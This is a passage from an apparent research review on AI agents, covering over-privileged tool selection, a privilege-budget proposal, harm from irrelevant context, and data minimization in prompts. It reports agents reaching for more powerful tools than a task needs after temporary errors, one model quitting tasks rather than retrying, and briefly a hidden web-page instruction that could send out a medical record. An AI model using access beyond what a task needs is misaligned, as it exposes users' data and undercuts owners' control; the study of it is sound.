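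Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error the first time the agent calls it. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

In 99 of the scenarios, the more powerful tools expose more data than the task needs, so these scenarios provide direct evidence about information as well as permissions. The rate in these scenarios ranged from 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5 percent for Qwen3-8B.

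Much of this behavior is a reaction to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in another 13, and after trying two in another 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, since it lowered one small model's rate from 68.8 to 62.5 percent but raised another's from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Rewarding the use of ordinary tools during training worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent with little loss of general ability.

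### Putting a price on access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes showing the agent how much privilege each option would require, so that it can take this into account when it plans. In the paper's motivating example, an agent has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository, which requires two read-only tools. A common type of access token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

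Under the proposal, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each extra permission expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can give one back early. A separate program enforces the limits, so the system doesn't depend on the agent's restraint.

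More powerful permissions cost more. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, according to the multiplier

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. One such combination is sensitive data, text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out or change something. An assistant that has read the user's medical record has one of the three, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. Once it has also read the clinic's web page, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. That would stop a hidden instruction on the page from sending out the record, but it would also stop an honest booking unless the user started a new session.

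Returning a permission doesn't lower the multiplier. If the assistant gives up access to the medical record, it still has the record in its context, so the system keeps counting the sensitive data until that context is discarded. This partly addresses the circularity problem, because the system can limit what the agent does after reading a document.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested the simplest form of the idea behind the proposal. They reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, with a note in each tool's description giving its privilege type and a cost from 1 to 10. They used no budgets, leases or enforced limits. The table shows results as percentages of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which the notes had the largest effect.

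| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Privilege notes | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Both | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

The notes alone mostly delayed the agent's use of powerful tools. It tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and then turned to a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. It did better with the instruction to retry, and better still when it could also see which tools had the same level of privilege.

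Notes of the same length about response times did not help, so the content mattered. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained when 30 percent of the costs were random. The rates are less stable, as Llama 3.1 8B chose a powerful tool too early in 55.9 percent of scenarios in the original study but 12.9 percent here.

An agent can also keep its privileges low by giving up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5 percent of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. When it was instructed to use least privilege, which included advice to retry, it completed 32 percent and used powerful tools even less.

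## How much irrelevant context harms performance

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models solved substantially fewer math word problems when the problems included one irrelevant sentence. Results for newer models range from almost no change in accuracy to the loss of more than a third of a model's score.

### Random text and hard negatives

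*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 11 existing tests of document question answering, reasoning, tool use, and traits such as social bias. Each model attempted 2,766 examples in four versions: with nothing added, a random document, a random chat history, or a hard negative. A language model wrote the hard negatives to resemble each question, and the researchers removed examples where a distractor might have helped. The table gives average scores.

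| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These are harmonic means, which give the worst scores much more weight than an ordinary average. A model that scored 90 on one test and 10 on another would have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. By the ordinary average, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.2 to 74.2 with random documents and to 57.0 with hard negatives. The choice of average matters most for the weakest model. With hard negatives, its harmonic mean fell by 81 percent, mainly because it scored 0.8 on one tool-use test, while its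 ordinary average fell by 45 percent.

The damage also varied widely by task. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition math, but from 87.3 to 37.4 on questions that combine facts from several documents and from 74.8 to 25.2 on retail customer service. A math problem contains everything needed to solve it, so there is less reason to consult the added text. That can't fully explain the difference, because scores on another test of document questions barely changed.

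Lee and colleagues argue that even random text can make a model misbehave. Random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test about survival instincts from 84.4 to 53.7, which supports the claim better than the result they cite, a drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias. That drop occurred with hard negatives, and random documents lowered the score only to 90.0.

### Tools made it worse, and most remedies failed

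Lee and colleagues then gave the models tools, including a search function and a calculator. The tools raised scores when the context contained no distractors, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues think the agents trusted whatever was in their context, carried mistaken ideas into later steps, and ran new searches based on them, which brought in more irrelevant text.

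They tried several remedies on smaller models. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B with hard negatives.

| Remedy | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| A prompt designed to help models find facts in a long context | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on examples that contain distractors | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers | 31.5 |
| The same, with an extra reward for picking out the helpful text | 33.4 |

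A model rewarded only for its answers can earn the reward by remembering or guessing them, and the extra reward addresses this weakness. Three automatic methods for rewriting or reorganizing the context brought little improvement. They rely on language models, which the distractors could also mislead, and they sometimes removed information the task needed. A minimizer that is just a general model with instructions might have the same problem.

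Although training on noisy examples backfired here, it can also help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a base model's factual accuracy by 30 to 40 percent, and that training it on questions with irrelevant context cut the loss to 10 percent.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang got a very different result in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026). They put 10,000 tokens of invented words made from random letters in front of questions from four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test. But its answers to individual questions changed considerably more, some for the better and some for the worse.

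To measure this, Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it. Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. Instability is the average size of the change over all N questions, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in accuracy among the 10 percent of questions with the largest drops. Suppose a test has four questions, and their accuracy changes by +0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. Average accuracy is unchanged, but instability is (0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2. A tenth of four questions is less than one question, so this example uses the worst quarter, which gives a worst-tail degradation of 0.4.

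A model's answers vary somewhat between runs even when nothing has changed, so Zhang and colleagues estimated this variation and subtracted it. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, in percentage points. Most models ran without reasoning. The last two can't turn it off, so they ran at the lowest setting.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing added | Change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
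|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning. Across the four tests, its instability never exceeded 4.9 points, and its average loss on the worst-affected tenth of a test never exceeded 12.2 points. At the other extreme, Mistral Large 3 lost an average of 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the same test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points overall from the gibberish.

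The questions alone did not predict which ones irrelevant context would harm. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between different models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00, and answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. A model's own uncertainty weakly predicted how much an answer would change, but did not predict whether it would get better or worse.

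A filter would have to be nearly perfect to prevent this. Ten invented tokens were enough to change some answers. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing at 100 tokens, so removing 99 percent of the irrelevant text would have helped it very little. Letting the model reason step by step worked better. This reduced GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

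### Reconciling the two results

The two experiments have one model, gpt-oss-120b, and one test, GPQA, in common, and the drops in score there were similar. Random documents lowered the score by 2.9 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment, from 78.2 to 75.3, and invented words lowered it by 2.1 points in Zhang and colleagues', from 63.4. The starting scores differ at least partly because Zhang and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting.

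Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what the researchers added and what they asked the models to do. Unlike invented words, which can't be mistaken for evidence, hard negatives are written to resemble it. Lee and colleagues also included tasks that depend on the context, while Zhang and colleagues used questions that can be answered without it. The harmonic mean widens the gap. Newer models probably account for some of the gap too, although neither experiment can show how much.

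More reasoning reduced instability in the gibberish experiment, but in Lee and colleagues' tests, models reasoned longer and answered less accurately as distractors became more similar to the question. Perhaps a model that reasons can easily dismiss nonsense but keeps reasoning about a plausible distractor.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much real documents harm performance when used as distractors. It used 270 questions, each with its answer in a single long document, and added two or four other documents. These were either hard negatives, which were on the same topic but did not contain the answer, or random documents, which were taken from the hard negatives for other questions. The two sets were therefore similar in length and kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

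| Model | Source only | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Adding four hard negatives lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 by about 6 points each, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 and 0.026). Gemini 3.5 Flash's score hardly changed. These losses are far smaller than the 50 points Gemini 2.5 Pro lost on some of Lee and colleagues' tests. The models are newer, but the distractors are also less misleading. A model that writes a distractor for a particular question can produce something close to planted misinformation, whereas last year's email about a dentist's appointment only happens to resemble what the assistant needs.

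A filter can easily remove random material, but doing so does little for accuracy. Hard negatives, which resemble the query but don't contain the answer, do more harm, and similarity searches tend to return them. *UNREAL* (2026) found that retrieved passages without the answer interfered more than the same number of random passages, and that the difference grew with the number of passages. A mediocre filter could therefore shorten the agent's context but leave distractors that are mostly hard negatives.

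### Whether length alone does harm

A long context might hurt performance even if nothing in it resembles the answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting up to 30,000 tokens between the facts of a problem and the question about them. They first checked that the models could still find the facts. When the inserted text came from essays, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percent.

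Du and colleagues then removed the distraction, first by replacing the essays with blank space and then by hiding the filler from the model's attention completely, so that only the distance remained. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama still lost 21 points on the multiple-choice problems and 50 on a coding test. Larger commercial models held up better with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school math, 3 on coding and 1 on multiple choice.

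They also found a simple remedy for models that can locate the facts. The model first copies out the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new context that contains only the copy. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on grade-school math from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a test of questions about documents.

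Liu (2026) disputes in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that these experiments measured the effect of length, because hiding tokens while keeping their positions creates large position gaps that never occur in training. Liu asked small open models to find a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, such as random numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time. When Liu hid the same filler, accuracy fell to around 50 percent.

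Blank space is also a poor way to test the effect of length. About 4,000 tokens of it lowered the same model's score on a multiple-choice test from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, while ordinary neutral filler lowered it only to 57.5 percent. Both of Du and colleagues' cleanest tests may therefore have measured how models react to strange input. Their essay result is harder to dismiss because essays are ordinary text and the problems required reasoning, whereas Liu's main task only required finding a fact.

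Liu's most dramatic result also needs a caveat. When the filler consisted of statements in the same format as the fact, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 tokens and above. But at those lengths, some statements always gave the river a different code, and nothing indicated which was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In shorter texts with the same kind of filler but no contradiction, accuracy stayed at 97 percent or higher.

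The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that contradictions are harmful than that similar-looking text is. Contradictions are a practical concern for an assistant that has stored two phone numbers for its user, one of them out of date. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) found that GPT-4o's answers became much less accurate and relevant when its memories of past conversations included material that looked similar but was incorrect. Irrelevant memories were associated with a smaller problem, a tendency to give less attention to constraints in the request.

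Removing irrelevant text may not help a stronger model. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) cut three quarters of a long conversation while keeping the exchange that Claude Opus had to find. The model's score fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How distraction works inside a model

One explanation for distraction starts with how a model divides its attention. At each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, every token in the context gets a relevance score. The share of attention that goes to the useful evidence is

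share = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all other tokens)

where s is the evidence's score and sⱼ is the score of another token. The exponentials make a high-scoring competitor far more important than a crowd of low-scoring ones. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens that score 1 each. The evidence still gets 89 percent of the attention. Add a single near-copy that also scores 10, and its share falls to 47 percent.

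Liu's measurements are consistent with this. The attention remaining on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how badly the models did, while text length explained 2 to 8 percent. Liu did not change the attention directly, so these are correlations. They also depend heavily on the texts with contradictions. Without those, attention explained at most 10 percent of the variation.

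Adding distractors also raises the chance that one of them will score highly. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Liu, 2026) models this by treating the highest-scoring distractor as the evidence's main rival. In this model, the lead the evidence needs grows with √(log N) for N distractors, so going from 100 distractors to 10,000 raises the required lead by only 41 percent.

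Text with no resemblance to the question can lower support for the right answer, which competition for attention doesn't explain. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied this effect in five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". The model gives each possible next word a score called a logit, and the table shows how an earlier sentence changes the logit for "Berlin".

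| Sentence placed first | Change in support for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers did almost as much damage as the false statement about Munich. Kukreja and colleagues traced the irrelevant sentence through the model:

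1. The model adds associated information to its representation of each word. "Germany" picks up facts about Germany, and "Computers" picks up words related to computers. The irrelevant sentence leaves the information about Germany almost unchanged.
2. Some attention heads copy content from the irrelevant sentence to the final position, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Other heads look for the kind of word the question calls for, in this case a city, and largely ignore the sentence about computers.
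4. About ten "intrusion heads" move part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. They add support for words related to computers and pass along less of the question's support for "Berlin".

Support for Berlin falls mostly because the intrusion heads take less information from the question. The model still has the information about Germany, and nothing in the sentence about computers counts against Berlin. The intrusion heads seem to read the irrelevant sentence directly, since interfering with the copies from step 2 barely changed what they did.

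To test the explanation, Kukreja and colleagues stopped the intrusion heads from reading the added context. This recovered 57 percent of the accuracy lost to distractors on four tests of math and question answering. Replacing the model's internal state at the final position with its state from a run without distractors recovered 97.6 percent, but this is not a practical fix because having that clean run makes the repair unnecessary.

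The model uses mostly different heads to read useful context, so blocking the intrusion heads did little harm when the context was helpful. Blocking 20 heads instead of ten recovered only 31 percent, because some of the additional heads also read useful context. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have, and no one has shown that the largest models work the same way.

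### Effects on moral judgment

Irrelevant text can also change a decision that has no answer key. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three open models (3 or 4 billion parameters) on moral questions preceded by short, mild stories about things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell.

Some questions had a clearly preferable answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, adding unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action by 30 points on average. But for every model, the probability was at most 9 points lower with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all.

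The mood of the story mattered much more when models judged other people. After an unpleasant story, Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one. The stories still shifted verdicts on longer Reddit dilemmas, which already contained plenty of irrelevant detail, but mostly in no consistent direction.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made two models more sensitive to them. Reasoning didn't solve the problem for Qwen3 4B either. In one case, the model reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and used that to help predict what the user would do next.

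That is a sensible prediction about a person, so the story may have been relevant after all. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. They also found smaller effects for GPT-4.1 than for the other models, so current models may be less susceptible. Still, an assistant deciding how firmly to answer a complaint may have many unrelated angry emails in its context, and a test that measures only task success would probably not detect their influence.

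### Irrelevant context during a long task

Most of these experiments test single answers, but an agent has to act many times while its context keeps growing. If irrelevant text added a 0.5 percent chance of a fatal mistake at every step, an agent would fail 22 percent of the 50-step tasks it would otherwise have completed. But agents can notice and correct many of their mistakes, and direct tests have not found losses that large.

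In one test in *VibeMemBench* (2026), three coding agents received a paragraph about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat before each task. Their success rates fell by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 percentage points, differences small enough to be due to chance. However, the paragraph was very short and clearly not documentation.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but context length may not be the main reason. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents working with their normal history, with extra padding, and with a compressed history. Success declined with the number of dependent steps in all three cases. Compression made the decline steeper, but padding did not. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding tasks. Among runs that averaged 40,000 to 80,000 tokens per step, success was 58 points lower on the deepest tasks than on the shallowest.

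Shortening the context can help if the harness does it well. In *You don't need long context* (2026), agents worked within a small context limit and compacted their history whenever they approached it. The best settings raised accuracy on one benchmark by 4.8 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming problems in several languages, the gains were only 1.7 and 0.7 points. A developer should expect somewhat smaller gains, because these figures come from choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results.

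There is still little evidence on models released in the second half of 2026. *CTXAgent* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same series of tasks with four ways of managing its context.

| Average context per request | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 289,000 tokens | 96.6% | $17.04 |
| 142,000 tokens | 96.6% | $9.02 |
| 94,000 tokens | 96.6% | $7.20 |
| 44,000 tokens | 96.6% | $4.84 |

This was a single run of each, and nearly every task succeeded, so a difference would have been hard to see. The extra text was also mostly the agent's own history, which is less likely to mislead it than someone else's documents. Still, a context more than six times as long cost more but did not visibly harm performance.

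### The size of h

These results give a rough estimate of h, the harm of carrying an item the task doesn't need, counting only lost accuracy. Ten thousand tokens of gibberish lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by at most 0.9 points, so if L, the loss from a failed task, is set at 100, h for a short irrelevant fact is probably well below 1. If the harm from four documents divides evenly among them, Luo and colleagues' results put h for a long document on the same topic as the right one at about 1.4 for GPT-5 mini, 1.6 for Grok 4.3 and 0.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

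When h is 1.6, the inclusion rule favors providing any document that has more than about a 1.6 percent chance of being necessary. For current models, accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to withhold material that is merely irrelevant. The main reasons to withhold it are privacy and cost. Costs rose by about a fifth when coding agents received context files.

Material that contradicts the right information seems to do more harm than material that is merely irrelevant. In Liu's shorter texts, accuracy fell from at least 97 percent without a contradiction to between 25 and 52 percent with one or more, which would put h at 45 or higher. Those were small models with no way to tell which statement was true, so a capable agent that can see dates should do better. Even so, if the harness can check only a few things before the assistant books the appointment, it should look for an old phone number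 before it looks for irrelevant details such as the user's favorite films.

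## Whether anyone can tell in advance what a task needs

Every filter on what an agent sees rests on a prediction about what the task needs. A minimizer that withholds the user's medication list from a booking assistant in effect assumes that the task almost certainly doesn't need it. A user who leaves their mailbox disconnected makes the same kind of guess, and so does an agent that decides not to open a file.

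Researchers can test guesses about what a task needs against an oracle, a selection of information found by search or with knowledge of the right answer. One way to build an oracle is to run the task many times with different details missing and record the smallest set that still works. This takes far more effort than doing the task once, so it is no use as an everyday filter, but it shows how little information the task needs and how close a guess comes to that minimum.

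### Searching for the least a model needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li ran the most direct test in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2026, first released in October 2025). They looked for the version of each chatbot message or exam question that revealed the least but still got a good answer.

GPT-4o first listed the sensitive details in each text, such as names, places, dates and health information. The search could keep a detail, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it and leave a placeholder. The problem is then to

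maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)); a)) ≥ γ

Here x is the message, a is the list of choices (one for each detail), and τ(x; a) is the message with those choices applied. F is the model that answers. R puts the original details back wherever the answer contains a placeholder or a vaguer phrase. Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the restored answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. Zhou and colleagues required the answer to be as good as the one the model gave to the full message.

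Because of R, a removed detail may still be useful. If a user wants a letter to their therapist, the model can write it without seeing the therapist's name, and software can fill in the name afterward. The search finds what the model has to see, which may be much less than the finished letter has to contain.

The search works as follows:

1. Change one detail at a time and leave the rest alone. If the answer fails both when the detail is missing and when it is vaguer, keep that detail permanently.
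2. Test the most private version that the first step allows.
3. If it fails, create new versions that each reveal one detail a little more, by making a removed detail vague or restoring a vague one.
4. Test the most private version not yet tried, and repeat until one passes.

A small model compared the versions two at a time and picked the more private one. Its choices matched people's on 71 percent of 150 pairs, and on 89 percent of the pairs where at least four fifths of the people agreed with each other. People agreed that much on only 73 pairs, so which version is "most private" is partly subjective.

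### A trip to Yosemite

In their slides, Zhou and colleagues apply the search to a request for a travel plan. Four people want to spend two days in San Francisco and one in Yosemite National Park, flying from Houston on January 25 and returning on January 28. Three options for each of six details give 3⁶ = 729 possible versions.

Removing either "San Francisco" or "Yosemite" alone makes the model ask for more information, so both must stay, at least in vague form. That leaves 2 × 2 × 3⁴ = 324 versions.

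| Detail | First version tested (failed) | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Vaguer | Vaguer |
| Yosemite National Park | Vaguer | Kept |
| California | Removed | Removed |
| Houston | Removed | Vaguer |
| January 25 | Removed | Removed |
| January 28 | Removed | Removed |

Few people would have guessed that the model could plan the trip without the dates but apparently needed a rough idea of where the travelers were coming from. A traveler might dispute that the dates were unnecessary, because snow closes some of Yosemite's roads in January and a plan written without the month could easily miss that. Under the judging instructions, the new answer only has to cover the key points of the request.

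### How small the minimum was

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 315 real chatbot messages from ShareGPT and WildChat, and on 218 multiple-choice questions from medical and legal tests. GPT-4o judged the answers to the chatbot messages. On the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right option five times in a row. The table shows, in percent, what the search did with the sensitive details for six of the nine models.

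| Model | Chat: kept | Chat: vaguer | Chat: removed | Multiple choice: kept | Multiple choice: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 85.7 | 1.1 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 82.6 | 1.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 0.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 12.0 | 69.9 | 3.7 | 91.7 |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 22.2 | 17.4 | 60.4 | 14.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69.7 | 11.0 | 19.3 | 56.2 | 32.1 |

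On the chatbot messages, GPT-5 needed 5.7 percent of the details in their original form, while the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed 69.7 percent. If stronger models need less, today's models may need even less than GPT-5 did. But size alone doesn't determine how much a model needs, since Exaone Deep needed more than a Qwen model that was less than a quarter of its size.

Zhou and colleagues asked two other models to guess the missing details from the rest of the message, to test whether GPT-5 could have worked them out. On each of the four sets of texts, the models correctly guessed at most 7.7 percent of the removed details and 14.9 percent of those made vaguer. GPT-5 also recovered few details from its own shortened messages.

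A bigger concern is that a model decided which answers were good enough. In a check with 75 people, GPT-4o agreed with them 94 percent of the time when they were unanimous, but only about 69 percent when at least three fifths agreed. In a separate comparison, people preferred the answer to the full message in 32.6 percent of choices and the answer to the shortened one in 30.5 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. Letting the judge accept answers it scored at 9 out of 10 gave a smaller minimum, but people noticed the loss of quality, favoring the answer to the full message by 42.5 to 26.6 percent.

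The multiple-choice results deserve less weight. Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine models had answered correctly in all five attempts with the full text. This makes it easier to attribute later failures to the missing details, but it also limits the test to questions a very small model can answer. GPT-4.1 nano still chose the right answers to the medical questions with 87 percent of the details about the patient's health removed, which is hard to explain by medical reasoning. The model may have been able to guess from the answer options, or it may have seen the questions in training, a risk Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

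### Asking models to predict the minimum

Zhou and colleagues then asked the models to act as minimizers. Each model was given the message, the list of details and the possible replacements, and had to choose the most private option for every detail without hurting the answer or being able to test its choices. Eight models took part, because Qwen2.5-0.5B couldn't follow the format. The table compares the share of details removed by search in both chat collections with seven models' predictions for WildChat. The predictions come from the 2025 version of the paper.

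| Model | Removed by search | Predicted: remove | Predicted: make vaguer | Predicted: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 12.5 | 61.3 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 1.8 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 0.5 | 58.5 | 41.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 75.3 | 0.7 | 97.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 2.0 | 97.6 | 0.5 |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 0.5 |

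Like people, the models overshared, though mostly by making details vaguer when they could have removed them. The two Claude models also kept a large share of the details unchanged. GPT-5 proposed to keep about a quarter of them, although the search had found that it needed about one in 17.

Zhou and colleagues count a prediction as successful if it is at least as private as the version the search found for GPT-5 and the answer still passes. Most predictions failed, but the test is harsh. One unnecessary detail can be enough to fail, and the test uses GPT-5's minimum for every model, even those that need more information. Some predictions were more private than the search result and still passed, so the search doesn't always find the true minimum.

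The predictions were also much better on some material. For the legal questions, GPT-5 proposed removing 86.6 percent of details, compared with 98.8 percent by search. For the medical questions it proposed removing only 54.6 percent, but this rose to 82.8 percent when the researchers deleted the instruction to prefer stronger protection "only if quality is unchanged". They conclude that the preference for vagueness comes from the models, not the prompt. That fits the ShareGPT messages, where the same change raised removal only from 13.8 to 18.9 percent, but on the medical questions GPT-5's caution seems to have come largely from the prompt's wording.

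Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may not know what information they need to solve a task. Part of the difficulty is that the meaning of a request doesn't determine what a particular model needs. Whether a model writes a worse travel plan without dates, for example, depends on how that model behaves, even though dates seem essential. The simplest way to find out is to compare plans it writes with and without them.

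### The same task with a different model

If each model needs a different minimum set of details, a filter that suits one model may remove details that another needs. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of details the search removed for both by the number it removed for at least one. On ShareGPT, the overlap with GPT-5 was 0.85 for GPT-4.1, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

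The figures are high partly because two models that can each do without most details are bound to overlap. At the removal rates in the first results table, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 would have an overlap of about 0.73 even if the search had picked details at random. The overlap beyond that suggests that capable models can do without many of the same details. The models agreed much less about what to make vaguer, where the highest overlap with GPT-5 on any of the four sets was 0.26.

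A filter for GPT-5 would therefore mostly suit GPT-4.1, but would remove many details that the smallest model needs. Zhou and colleagues recommend that companies release a predictor with each model. They also point out that small models can run on the user's own device, where giving them more information is less risky.

The amount of instruction a model needs also varies. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) tested a 1,749-character example of how to turn a programming request into a logical formula. It used delta debugging, which programmers use to isolate the part of an input that causes a bug. A program deleted a piece of the prompt, ran the model again, and kept the deletion if the output stayed the same. It then tried smaller pieces until it could delete nothing more without changing the output.

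Llama 3.3 70B produced the same formulas with 87 percent of the example removed, while Mistral Small 24B did so with at most 38 percent removed. Larger models generally needed less of the example, but Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, needed less than the larger Mistral model and still worked with 64 percent removed. The shortened examples tended to keep labels and formulas but not ordinary prose, and some models' shortened examples also worked for most other models. Alfageeh and colleagues studied one example and two test inputs, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but they compared the models on the same material.

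### When the oracle has already found the code

Programming has a clearer standard of success than travel planning because finished code either passes its tests or fails. Sam-Bodden compared trimmed code, whole files, and a third selection that added outlines of the surrounding code. The comparison used all 70 usable problems in SWE-bench Verified whose correct solution changes at least two files.

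| What the model received | Problems solved | Average tokens | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little more than the code to be edited | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |
| The same, with outlines of the rest | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| The whole of each file | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |

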